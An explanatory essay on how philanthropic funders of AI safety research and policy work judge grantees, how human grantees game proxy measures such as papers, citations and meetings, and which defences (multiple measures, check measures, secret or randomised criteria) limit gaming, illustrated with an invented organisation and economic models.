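# Evaluation designs that resist gaming by AI safety grantees

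## How AI safety grantees are judged and how the measures get gamed

AI safety is research and political work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Philanthropists fund much of this work outside the AI companies. They cannot see how much risk a grant removed, so they decide whom to fund again based on papers, citations or meetings with officials. These are proxy measures, observable things that stand in for the real goal. A grantee is an organisation or researcher that receives a grant or is applying to renew one. Gaming means raising a measured score in ways that do not advance the funder's goal, whether or not the grantee breaks any rule.

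Five defences often come up in discussions of gaming. A funder can score grantees on several weak measures instead of one, and it can keep its criteria secret or change them. It can ask grantees in advance for a theory of change, a written chain of steps from their activities to the result the funder wants. It can also have independent auditors review the work once it is over, and reward grantees who report their failures honestly. Most of the evidence on these defences comes from economics, medicine, education and public administration, where outcomes are easier to count than in AI safety.

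### Who pays, and for what

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Going by public grant lists, it gave about $400 million to AI safety and related causes in 2025 and may give about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million in 2025 and is on course for several times that. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, made no grants in the field in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes about $35 million a year, mostly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. All these figures are estimates, and some money is counted twice because it passes through two funders.

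Grants vary widely in size. Manifund, an open platform for small projects, spread roughly $6 million over 234 grants in 2025, an average of about $26,000 each. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 as general support, meaning the money is not tied to a particular project.

Some grantees do technical research, either studying how to train AI systems to behave as intended or building tests for dangerous abilities. Others write policy papers, draft bills and lobby for them. Training programmes teach students and mid-career professionals and try to place them in laboratories or government offices. Much policy work is further removed from legislation. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, describes one grant that pays for large-scale opinion polling and for a newsroom that has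 placed stories in *The Times*, the *Financial Times* and on BBC Radio. The grant is meant to protect Britain's AI safety institutions while they are politically vulnerable.

If those institutions survive, the polling may have saved them, or they may never have been in danger. Several groups usually work on the same issue at once, and we can't observe what would have happened in Britain if the newsroom had gone unfunded. The counterfactual impact of a grant, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is hard to establish in most policy work, but AI safety adds two difficulties. The harm that funders fear most would happen once or not at all, so they can't track a falling number of cases, as a malaria programme can. Experts also disagree about whether some effects are good or bad, so one funder may count a law that slows AI development as a success while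 another counts it as a mistake.

### One organisation, four rising numbers

Funders therefore fall back on what they can count. The Larkfield Centre, an invented example, has eight staff and a grant of $1.5 million a year. Its goal is a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. In its first year, Larkfield publishes four papers, collects 60 citations and holds 30 meetings with officials, and three graduates of its fellowship take government jobs. The funder renews the grant and accidentally reveals that these numbers helped.

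In the second year Larkfield publishes nine papers, mostly by splitting what would have been four into shorter ones. Citations rise to 150 because the papers cite one another and two friendly organisations have begun trading citations with Larkfield. Meetings rise from 30 to 80, but most are now introductory coffees with junior staff, which are easier to arrange than the first year's long sessions with the two committee lawyers drafting the bill. Eight fellows find government jobs, since the programme now admits people who already had an offer. One of them writes a memo on AI incidents that reaches the minister, who does the opposite of what it recommends, but the placement still counts.

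The bill has not advanced. Nobody at Larkfield has lied, and every number in the annual report is accurate. The report also mentions twenty policy recommendations, but not that the ministry has adopted four of them, because the funder did not ask. Papers, meetings and recommendations are outputs, which are things the grantee produces. The funder wanted an outcome, a change in the world such as a law that uses the work, and a grantee can double its outputs without achieving any more outcomes.

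Larkfield's staff may not notice the drift. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes what accounting researchers call strategy surrogation, in which managers forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in for the goal and start to treat it as the goal.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two social scientists described the general problem in the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The Bank of England had found a stable relation between interest rates and the money supply, but the relation stopped holding when the Bank tried to steer by it. Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied the evaluation of social programmes, wrote that the more a quantitative indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure people face to corrupt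 it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The popular version, that a measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure, is a later paraphrase.

Goodhart's and Campbell's laws overlap, but they describe different losses to a funder. Under Goodhart's law, the funder loses information because Larkfield's citation count no longer tracks its influence. Under Campbell's law, the work itself also gets worse, because the staff who arrange coffees have less time for the committee lawyers. A funder that ignored the citation count would avoid being misled by it, but the work would still suffer unless Larkfield knew that the funder was ignoring the count.

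Measures can fail even when grantees are honest. Manheim gives the example of height in basketball. Height and skill are correlated across the population, but among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Similarly, a funder that picks the ten most-cited organisations out of two hundred will pick some that were lucky or that work in a crowded subfield where everyone gets cited.

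### The two-task problem

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the incentive side of the problem its standard mathematical form. They asked what happens when a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, whereas economists had mostly asked how strongly to reward a worker for a single task. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

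In the simplest version, a grantee spends *t*₁ hours on work that the funder can measure and *t*₂ hours on work that it cannot. Each measured hour brings a reward *b*. The grantee's own cost *C*, in fatigue and forgone leisure, depends only on the total number of hours. The grantee then chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to maximise

*b* · *t*₁ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If the grantee moves one hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one, total hours stay the same, so the burden of the work doesn't change, but the reward rises by *b*. However small *b* is, the grantee gains by moving more hours until *t*₂ reaches zero. If *b* is zero, the grantee has no reason to favour either task and may as well divide the time as the funder asks. Holmström and Milgrom also assumed that people will do some work without a bonus. From this they derived their best-known result, that a fixed wage beats any payment by results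 when nothing is achieved unless the unmeasured task gets some time.

A grant has no explicit *b*, but the prospect of renewal creates an implicit one. If ten more meetings raise Larkfield's chance of renewing a $1.5 million grant by five percentage points, they are worth $75,000 in expectation, or $7,500 each. One of those meetings could be a coffee with a junior official, which takes a few hours of staff time.

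The bare model overstates how readily people game a measure when they care about their work, as most AI safety grantees presumably do. Suppose a Larkfield analyst values the good done by an hour of drafting with the committee lawyers at 5, and by an hour of countable meetings at 2. The analyst will now switch to meetings only if the reward for an hour of them exceeds 3. Commitment to the mission therefore makes gaming less likely, but a large enough reward overcomes it. A reward for one task also does less harm if the tasks help each other. When writing a paper makes it easier to draft the bill, a reward for papers can increase both. Whether a proxy does harm thus depends on how the grantee's tasks affect each other, which a funder can find out only by knowing the work fairly well.

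### Manheim's list of remedies

Manheim sets out options beyond a bad bonus or a fixed wage, drawn from business, education, medicine and academia. Six of them apply directly to grants.

| Remedy | How it limits gaming | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | With several measures, fewer parts of the goal carry zero weight | Evaluators must find out how each new measure could be gamed; grantees lose track of what matters |
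| Secrecy | Grantees cannot aim at a measure they do not know | It fails if the goal itself is unclear, and wears off as people infer the measure from who gets rewarded |
| Randomisation | Chance sets some of the weights, so effort spent on gaming any one measure pays less on average | Random weights do not match real importance, and grantees may find them unfair |
| Criteria chosen afterwards | Evaluators see the results first and can discard a measure that somebody gamed | Feedback comes late, and evaluators gain room for favouritism |
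| Human judgement | Peers notice sloppy work that a count misses | It takes up working time and invites flattery, or infighting when one person's gain is another's loss |
| Limited incentives | Grantees need to reach a standard and gain nothing by going past it | Those below the line may still cheat to reach it; those above it may relax |

The drawbacks arise because the properties Manheim wants in any measure conflict with one another. A measure should be cheap, fair, and simple enough for participants to understand what they have to do. Both sides need to trust that nobody is manipulating it, and it should resist corruption by the people who administer it as well as by those it scores. It should also be fast, because people learn little from feedback that arrives years later. Secrecy makes a measure harder to game but reduces trust in it. Human judges can catch what a formula misses, but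 they cost more and can be bribed.

Combining remedies can also offset their weaknesses. Criteria chosen afterwards arouse less suspicion if the evaluator announces beforehand that it will only drop or reweight measures from a published list, or that it will choose by lottery. But diversifying the measures adds little when one trick defeats them all. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does not help if they cheat on tests. Larkfield's paper and citation counts have this weakness, because splitting one study into several papers raises both.

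Manheim also allows for using measures only as feedback, with no rewards attached, or not measuring at all. This is close to the fixed wage in the two-task model. Manheim supports the full list of remedies with argument and examples but does not test them against each other, so field evidence is needed to determine how well each performs.

### What donors can find out now

AI safety has no public charity evaluator like GiveWell, which publishes its reasoning and its estimates of what a donation to global health achieves. GiveWell expects to make more than $1 billion in grants in 2026, about as much as Coefficient Giving alone may spend on AI safety. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public cost-effectiveness analyses of AI safety charities and was told that none were published regularly. The best-known annual comparison, by a writer called Larks, had never included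 concrete measures of impact and had stopped in 2021. Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but as part of a service to clients who give more than $100,000 a year.

Bloggers fill part of the gap. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025) gives frank opinions on a long list of organisations. It leaves out, without naming them, those that would be a poor use of the next dollar and those that a full opinion would not help. A reader who does not find Larkfield there cannot tell whether the author thought badly of it or never looked at it. Funders know more than they publish, and people disagree about whether they should publish their criteria.

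Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, asked 22 major donors for their views on AI governance, the part of the field concerned with laws and institutions. The donors had chosen well-paid careers in order to give money away, and 13 of them could not tell whether governance work achieves anything. Those 13 included four of the six who worked at leading AI companies, so closeness to the technology did not help much. The sample is small, and Future Matters has an interest in the subject because it runs coordination groups in the field and has received $301,600 from Founders Pledge. The donors' uncertainty could mean that good work is going unreported or that there is little effect to report, and a donor without an outside check cannot tell which.

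More such donors are on the way. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects Anthropic's and OpenAI's public offerings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Employees have pledged perhaps $23 billion more, which the company will match more than twice over. The seven co-founders have promised 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but the promise is not legally binding.

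Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. The co-founders have not settled on recipients, charities for global health and animal welfare are courting the employees, and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares before spring 2027. Brooks (2026), in *We're building grantmaking.ai*, still expects the field to receive billions and to have too few experienced grantmakers to spend the money well. The project Brooks leads is a public database of AI safety organisations with reviewers' recommendations, so that a newcomer with $500,000 can quickly find fifteen projects that several trusted people admire. When a reader asked about the downsides, Brooks said they included gaming of the platform and popularity contests, but thought they were manageable.

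More money may not lead to more gaming. Applicants who get turned down learn to imitate whatever funders seem to like, so a richer field with fewer rejections might leave people freer to follow their own judgement. In the two-task model, gaming depends on *b*, the amount by which a higher score improves the chance of a grant, and *b* can fall while total spending grows. The worry is that new donors may raise *b* because they know less about the grantees. Someone choosing from a database for the first time sees Larkfield's 80 meetings but doesn't know about the committee lawyers, whom a grantmaker who has followed Larkfield for years would know about.

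### Three questions for each defence

To tell whether a defence reduces gaming, a funder needs evidence besides the score, because the score could fall if grantees game it less or do less work, and rise if they do better work or game it more cleverly.

A defence can reduce gaming without improving grantees' work. Larkfield's staff might give up the coffees and return to the committee lawyers, or they might spend the time guessing at the funder's new criteria or doing whatever looks safest.

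Defences against gaming also burden honest grantees. If five funders each ask for two days of extra reporting, Larkfield loses ten working days even if it never inflated a number. Secrecy leaves a conscientious organisation guessing as much as a cynical one, and a lottery can take money from good work. But doing nothing also harms honest grantees because, as Manheim points out, people who pursue the real goal and ignore the perverse incentives lose out to those who exploit them.

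## Scoring a grantee on several weak measures

A funder that distrusts the Larkfield Centre's citation count can collect four other measures, then weight and add all five to produce a composite score. Manheim calls this remedy diversification. Averaging several measures reduces the effect of luck on the score and can also make gaming less profitable, but a set of measures may do one of these well and the other badly.

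### Averaging out luck

Every proxy contains some error. A paper may collect citations because a famous researcher happened to mention it, and a fellow may get a government job because a friend had just left one. Suppose each of *k* measures equals the grantee's real merit plus an error with variance *s*², and any two of the errors have correlation *r*. The error in the plain average then has variance

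*s*²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

With *s*² = 1 and five measures, this comes to 0.2 if the errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, it comes to 0.68, so using five measures removes only about a third of the variance. Twenty measures with the same correlation would bring it down to 0.62, and no number of them could bring it below 0.6. But adding one measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the original five would bring it down to 0.5.

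### Making gaming less profitable

Gaming needs a separate calculation because a grantee chooses how much to inflate a score. Suppose each point on the final score is worth one unit to the grantee, and inflating a measure by *g* points takes staff time worth *c* · *g*² / 2. The time required rises faster than *g* because the grantee does the easiest padding first. With a single measure, the grantee maximises *g* − *c* · *g*² / 2 and stops at *g* = 1/*c*, where the staff time for a little more padding would be worth as much as the points it adds.

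Suppose the funder averages five measures with equal weights, and each takes a different trick to inflate. A point of padding on one measure adds only a fifth of a point to the score, so the grantee pads each by only 1/(5*c*) points, which raises the average by the same amount. If *c* is 0.1, inflation falls from ten points to two, and the staff time spent on padding also falls to a fifth. But if one trick raises all five measures, a point of padding adds a full point to the average, and inflation returns to 1/*c*.

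Many tricks also take work to set up. Larkfield had to find two organisations willing to trade citations before it could gain anything. In the model, the grantee's net gain is 1/(2*c*) from gaming the only measure but 1/(50*c*) from gaming one of five, so a modest amount of set-up work may make the trick not worth learning.

One measure that is easy to inflate can undo much of this. If the fifth measure takes a tenth as much effort to inflate as each of the others, the average rises by 0.56/*c* instead of 0.2/*c*. Cutting that measure's weight from 20% to 10%, and splitting the remaining 90% equally among the other four, reduces the rise to about 0.3/*c*.

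### Measures that share a cause

A grantee may be able to game several measures in the same way even if their errors are unrelated. Larkfield's counts of workshop guests and of policy recommendations have little to do with each other, but Larkfield reports both, and a habit of generous counting would inflate both. Measures with correlated errors, on the other hand, may have to be gamed separately. Press coverage and meetings with officials both jump in a month when an AI accident is in the news, but padding a list of press cuttings and padding a diary take separate work. A funder therefore can't learn from past correlations alone how hard it would be to game a set of measures.

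Several popular proxies in AI safety depend on a group's reputation among insiders. The field is small, and many of the people who cite a group's papers also invite its staff to speak, hire its fellows and answer a funder's reference calls. When insiders overrate a research agenda, they overrate it on all these measures. A group can also raise all of them together by choosing fashionable topics and hosting retreats for insiders. Reputation may well be deserved, so one such measure is worth having, but a fourth adds little to the first three.

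Measures are harder to game when they come from different kinds of people. A committee lawyer who has never heard of Larkfield's funders can judge whether its draft clauses were usable. A programmer from outside the field can try to reproduce its published results, and a company that opposed the bill can say which arguments were hardest to answer. These people have their own biases, but Larkfield would need a different way to game each assessment.

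### Adding scores, setting minimums or keeping them separate

Adding scores together lets a grantee's strengths make up for its weaknesses. Suppose Larkfield scores 9 out of 10 for papers, 8 for citations, 9 for meetings, 8 for placements and 1 for contributions to the text of the bill, which averages 7. A two-person group that only drafts legislation scores 1, 1, 4, 0 and 10 on the same measures, an average of 3.2. A funder that wants the law passed might well prefer the drafters, but their composite score is far lower. Adding scores also encourages a grantee to spend its next hour on whichever measure it can raise most easily.

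A minimum on every measure stops a grantee from neglecting any of them. With a minimum of 3, Larkfield would have to go back to the bill. The drafters would also fail unless they started writing papers and placing fellows. Minimums also give up the benefit of averaging. If a good grantee has a 10% chance of falling short on each of five measures through bad luck, and the errors are unrelated, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one.

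The funder can also look at the five scores separately, without adding them up. It would then notice that Larkfield meets everybody and drafts almost nothing. Grantees have no formula to optimise, although they will try to work out the funder's habits from its decisions. This method leaves more room for favouritism, since the funder can stress whichever score suits the group it already likes. Separate scores seem the best of the three methods for grantees that do very different jobs, with minimums only for things every grantee must have, such as truthful accounts.

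When the measures are the opinions of several judges, the funder can take the median instead of the average. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, has scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, at one time 2.9. If three judges give 2, 2 and 3, a friend of the applicant who adds a 5 lifts the average to 3.0, and the grant is approved. The median would be 2.5, below the threshold. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives a general proof that a panel member can manipulate an average by misreporting a judgement, but not a median. One drawback of medians is that the panel's answers to related questions may be inconsistent. For example, its median estimates of a grant's two benefits may not add up to its median estimate of the total. A median also doesn't help if the applicant has charmed most of the panel.

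### Giving less weight to measures that are easy to manipulate

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight a decision should give to a number that people can inflate. In their model, each applicant has a natural level, which the funder wants to know, and a gaming ability. The applicant inflates the number in proportion to that ability and to the weight *β* the funder gives it.

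A naive funder sets the weight *β* to 1, because before anyone was gaming the measure, an extra point on it went with an extra point of merit. Applicants then start to pad, and the measure becomes less informative. The funder studies the new data and lowers the weight, so applicants pad less. After some rounds the weight may settle at, say, 0.7, where it best fits the data that applicants produce in response to it. Frankel and Kartik proved that the funder should go lower still, in this example perhaps to 0.6. A small cut from 0.7 barely reduces accuracy, because 0.7 was the best fit to the data, but it immediately reduces padding.

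The simplest case of the model shows how much is at stake. If merit has a variance of 1, and gaming ability varies independently of merit with a variance of 0.87, the funder's mean squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + 0.87*β*⁴

This is 0.87 at the naive weight of 1, 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.27 at 0.6, so most of the gain comes from recognising that people game the measure at all. Frankel and Kartik count only the accuracy of the decisions, so a funder that also cares about the hours grantees spend on padding should cut the weight further.

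The lower weight works only if the funder keeps to it. With *β* at 0.6, grantees pad less, so the data would now justify a weight of about 0.75. A programme officer who sees this will be tempted to raise the weight, and grantees who expect that will keep padding.

Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, extended the problem to several measures. If all grantees were equally good at padding, the funder could subtract the padding and lose no information. If every group added twenty empty meetings, for instance, their order would stay the same. But grantees differ. A large organisation with an office in Washington can fill its diary easily, while a scrupulous small one cannot or will not, and the funder mistakes skill at filling diaries for merit. In Ball's main case, the best composite puts too little weight on some measures, to discourage padding, and too much on others, so that the score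 is still right on average. The more grantees differ in their ability to pad a measure, the more its weight should fall. The weight should also fall further if the measure would be very informative without gaming, because such a measure would otherwise carry a large weight and attract the most padding.

In Ball's model, the decision-maker sees only the total, because someone who saw the parts would reweight them. This conflicts with the case for keeping scores separate. A funder that sees all five scores can spot Larkfield's neglect of the bill, but it will find it harder to keep its promise to discount meetings.

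Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this kind of adjustment in a field experiment in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their smartphones. They first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, such as the number of texts they sent, to find out how easily each could be shifted. Later they offered participants up to about $10 if the app classed them as, for example, high earners. They randomly varied whether the app used ordinary statistical weights or weights adjusted for ease of manipulation.

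Outgoing texts were about 14 times cheaper to manipulate than outgoing calls. For predicting income, the adjusted formula cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters and the weight on calls by 13%. When participants knew the formula, the adjusted version reduced the typical error across all the predicted traits from $4.64 to $4.13, or 11%. For income alone, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. In simulations, dropping the most easily manipulated measures sometimes did worse, because it also threw away useful information.

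A funder of AI safety could not copy the whole method. Björkegren and colleagues knew each participant's income from a survey, but nobody knows grantees' true merit, so a funder could not calculate weights from it. A funder also can't easily pay grantees to pad their numbers as a test, but it can ask people who have run nonprofits which numbers are easiest to pad. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments, the costs implied by their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, weights based on these guesses still improved one of two predictions substantially and made little difference to the other.

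### The argument over padded meetings

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington that closed in 2025 after several AI safety funders had turned it down. He complained that none of them had told him how many meetings, press mentions or edits to bills they expected for the money. One grantmaker defended the vagueness, fearing that if funders scored advocates by their meetings with congressional staff, groups might book hundreds of poor meetings with less relevant staffers.

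Green-Lowe answered that a funder can add a factor for the quality of the meetings, and keep adding factors until together they come close to what it wants. He had spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services, where he checked how many people slept in a shelter and whether the beds were clean and large enough. Food inspectors publish their checklists, and nobody worries that restaurants will sweep their floors just to pass. He thought a million-dollar grant with a five-page rubric gives a grantee little reason to inflate its results, especially if the funder can overrule the score.

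The shelter and the restaurant are favourable cases. Clean beds are part of what the funder is paying for, an inspector can see them, and the easiest way to pass is usually to wash the sheets. A meeting with an official, by contrast, is valuable only for what the official does afterwards.

For meetings, much depends on how quality enters the score. Suppose half of Larkfield's score comes from the number of meetings, with 80 earning the full 10 points, and half from their average quality out of 10. In the first year it holds 30 meetings with an average quality of 7, which gives a score of about 5.4. In the second year it holds 80 with an average quality of 3, and the score rises to 6.5. Adding coffees still raises the score, even though the rubric now includes quality. A better rubric would count only meetings that reach a certain standard, such as working sessions on the text of a bill. If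 Larkfield held twelve of those in the first year and three in the second, its score would fall.

Someone also has to judge the quality. If Larkfield writes up its own meetings, flattering notes will inflate both halves of the score. The funder could ask the officials instead, which makes padding harder, but officials are busy and tend to be polite about people they have met.

Green-Lowe's claim that padding would not be worth the effort depends on the number of factors. An extra meeting was worth $7,500 to Larkfield when meetings weighed heavily in its renewal. If meetings are one of twenty equally weighted factors, an extra one is worth $375, which is close to the cost of a few hours of staff time. So a long rubric can make padding not worth the effort, provided that grantees have to game each factor in a different way. But the funder then has to verify twenty factors, and honest grantees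 have to document them.

### School tests and check measures

A check measure is one the funder collects but never rewards, to test whether the rewarded measures have been inflated. Some of the clearest evidence on how check measures work comes from American schools in the 1990s, where pupils took one test with consequences and another without.

In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and its results affected how teachers and head teachers were evaluated and sometimes their pay. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the state test with a national test that carried no rewards. The national test was hard to prepare for because each pupil in the sample answered only some of the questions and outsiders ran the sessions. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations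 on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on the national one. More than half of the gain did not appear on the national test, and reading scores were rising across the country anyway.

Results were better in fourth-grade mathematics, where Texan pupils gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations on the national test between 1992 and 1996, well above the national trend. Their gains on the state test were larger still, so Texas seems to have had both real progress and inflated scores. Some of the difference might also arise because the two tests covered different skills.

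Chicago introduced similar pressure in 1996–97. It put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and held back pupils in certain grades who failed. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, compared the results with the city's own trend since 1990 and with other Midwestern cities. Scores rose sharply on the test used for these decisions, with no comparable rise on a state test that had no consequences. In mathematics, pupils improved most at computation and number concepts, which the first test emphasised, and hardly at all at estimation or problems with several steps. Schools also moved more pupils into special education, which often exempted them from the test. Scores in science and social studies grew more slowly than those in reading and mathematics.

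Rewarding science as well might have corrected that last problem. But more tests would not have stopped schools from exempting weak pupils, because exempting them raises the average in every subject. Texas and Chicago were not unusual. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states, including some with quite different testing systems.

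A check measure has to track changes over time. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, found that schools' scores on rewarded and unrewarded tests had an average correlation of 0.88, but the correlation between their yearly gains was only 0.45, and in Chicago it was −0.02. The correlation between gains is lower partly because of noise, since a yearly gain is the difference between two imperfect scores. In Florida it was 0.71, so rewarding a test does not always make its gains meaningless. Still, if a funder's composite score agrees with expert opinion this year, that tells the funder little about whether a grantee's improvement since last year is real.

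Daniel Koretz, an education researcher who has long studied score inflation, proposed building a check for it into the rewarded test. Some questions would cover the same material in an unfamiliar form, so drilling on old papers would not help pupils answer them. If pupils improve much more on the familiar questions than on the unfamiliar ones, the gap gives an estimate of the inflation. Trials with New York's state mathematics tests found signs of inflation.

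For Larkfield, the funder could ask the committee's lawyers each year which outside groups had changed the text of the bill, and keep the answers out of its renewal decisions. If meetings rise from 30 to 80 while the lawyers mention Larkfield no more often than before, the extra meetings were probably padding. But this check is less reliable than the Texas comparison, which averaged the scores of many pupils, because three lawyers may forget who sent them a useful paragraph. A funder with forty grantees could learn whether meeting counts in general had become inflated, but not reliably whether Larkfield's had. It would also have to ignore the answers when deciding close cases, because grantees who suspect that the lawyers' opinions count will start courting the lawyers for praise.

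### English hospital star ratings

From 2001 to 2005, England's National Health Service gave every hospital trust a composite score of zero to three stars, based on about fifty kinds of targets. Managers of trusts with no stars risked losing their jobs, and top-rated trusts got more freedom to run their own affairs. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood examined the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

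Reported waiting times improved a great deal. In 2002, 23% of emergency patients spent more than four hours in the department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. But official figures for 2004–05 showed 96% of patients leaving within four hours, while only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but probably not by enough to explain the whole 19-point gap. Some patients waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their records of response times to meet an eight-minute target. Bevan and Hood found signs of real improvement alongside the gaming, as there had been in Texas.

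Using fifty measures did not prevent this, partly because they did not count equally. A few key targets, many of them about waiting times, largely determined the star ratings. In the model, a hospital scored on fifty equal measures that each need a separate trick could inflate its average by only 0.02/*c*. If five of the fifty carry 90% of the weight, it could inflate its average by 0.16/*c*, about the same as with six equal measures. An AI safety funder can create the same problem by publishing a dozen criteria but renewing grants mostly on citations and references.

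## Keeping the criteria undisclosed

English hospitals knew which targets would decide their star ratings, and Bevan and Hood thought this made gaming easier. In 2004 they called for more randomness in the assessment, even if that made it less open. They compared it to an exam, where students who have not seen the questions are safest studying the whole syllabus. Jeremy Bentham had made much the same argument about civil service exams in 1830.

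The magazine *U.S. News* published the weights behind its ranking of American law schools, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' success in finding jobs. Some schools gamed the ranking by cutting their full-time intake to raise their median test score, and some by creating jobs for their own graduates. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would no longer fully disclose its methods. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, start from examples like these and work out when the benefits of hiding the weights outweigh the drawbacks.

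### What a funder can hide

Larkfield's funder could keep a fixed rule secret, such as renewing whichever groups contribute most to the text of bills. Grantees gradually work out this kind of rule as they see who gets renewed.

With randomised weighting, the funder would publish a list of measures that may count and draw lots at the end of the year to decide which ones do. Larkfield would know everything except the result of the draw, which nobody could leak in advance.

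A funder that chooses its criteria after seeing the results has nothing to leak either, though this leaves it room for favouritism.

Some funders have no explicit criteria. Their staff read each application and decide what seems best. Larkfield might get the same polite letter from them as from a funder with a hidden rule, but all it could discover is the staff's habits and tastes.

### Tossing a coin between two tasks

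In Holmström and Milgrom's two-task problem, the funder could measure only one of the tasks. Ederer and colleagues let the funder measure both, but assume that it does not know which one the grantee finds easier. Let *e*₁ be Larkfield's effort on papers and *e*₂ its effort on drafting legislation with the committee lawyers. Drafting is half as hard again for Larkfield, so its total burden is

*z* = *e*₁ + 1.5*e*₂

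and the burden costs it *z*²/2, which means that each extra unit hurts more than the last.

Under an open rule, the funder pays 6 for each unit of either task. A unit of burden then earns Larkfield 6 if it goes into papers but only 4 if it goes into drafting. Larkfield therefore works only on papers and stops when one more unit would cost it more than 6, which gives *e*₁ = 6 and *e*₂ = 0.

Now the funder announces that it will pay 12 per unit on one task and nothing on the other, and that a coin toss will decide which. The average reward is still 6 per unit on each task. If Larkfield cared only about averages, it would go on writing papers. But a group with salaries to pay would usually accept a lower income to avoid a gamble. The model assumes constant absolute risk aversion. At the value used in this example, 0.05, Larkfield would give up about 2.4 units of income to avoid a coin toss for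 winning or losing 10.

If Larkfield only writes papers, it gets nothing when the coin picks drafting, which is when it would most value some extra income. It therefore plans as though the worse result were more likely than it is. Call the weight it gives to that result *q*. At the best split, one more unit of each task brings in as much, after this weighting, as it costs:

12(1 − *q*) = *z* for papers

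12*q* = 1.5*z* for drafting

Adding the two lines gives 12 = 2.5*z*, so *z* is 4.8 and *q* is 0.6. Larkfield behaves as though drafting had a 60% chance of being the task that counts.

The gap between the two tasks follows from the weights. The two possible payments differ by 12(*e*₁ − *e*₂). With this kind of risk aversion, a difference of that size makes extra income exp(0.05 · 12 · (*e*₁ − *e*₂)) times as valuable after the bad result as after the good one. That ratio has to equal 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so

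*e*₁ − *e*₂ = ln(1.5) / (0.05 · 12) ≈ 0.68

Together with *z* = 4.8, this gives about 2.3 units of papers and 1.65 of drafting. The work is far more balanced, but the total has fallen from 6 to about 4.

### When the funder gains

Under the coin toss, the funder gets 3.7 fewer units of papers than under the open rule and 1.65 more units of drafting. The funder gains overall if a unit of drafting is worth more than about 2.2 units of papers. This comparison slightly understates the value of the coin toss, because it also puts a smaller burden on Larkfield, and in the model the funder has to compensate the grantee for its burden. An open rule that paid 4.8 per unit would put the same burden on Larkfield and produce 4.8 units of papers. Compared with that rule, the coin toss is better for the funder if a unit of drafting is worth a little more than 1.5 units of papers.

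The figure of 1.5 is also the ratio of the effort the two tasks require. This reflects Ederer and colleagues' proof that an open rule is always better for the funder if the funder's desire for balance is no stronger than the grantee's preference for the easier task.

The coin toss also exposes Larkfield to risk, since it receives about 28 if the coin picks papers and 20 if it picks drafting. Because Larkfield has balanced its work, it needs only about 0.4 units of extra pay to make up for this. Errors in the measures matter more, because a reward based on one measure loses the benefit of averaging. If the errors are unrelated and each has variance *s*², they give the open payment of 6 on each task a variance of 72*s*², compared with 144*s*² for a payment of 12 on one task. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the variance is 144*s*² either way. Randomising therefore suits measures that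 are precise or share the same errors, because averaging them would do little.

A funder can make the draw less extreme by also giving some weight to the task the coin doesn't pick. Paying 10 for the chosen task and 2 for the other cuts the variance from luck to 104*s*², but widens the gap between papers and drafting from 0.68 to 1.5. If the other task earns two-thirds as much as the chosen one, Larkfield stops drafting altogether.

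Openness also works better when the funder knows its grantee well. A grantmaker who knows that Larkfield finds drafting harder can offer 4.8 per unit for papers and 7.2 for drafting. Both tasks then earn Larkfield the same per unit of burden, so it has no reason to refuse an even split of 1.9 units each. This split produces more drafting than the coin toss does and involves no gamble.

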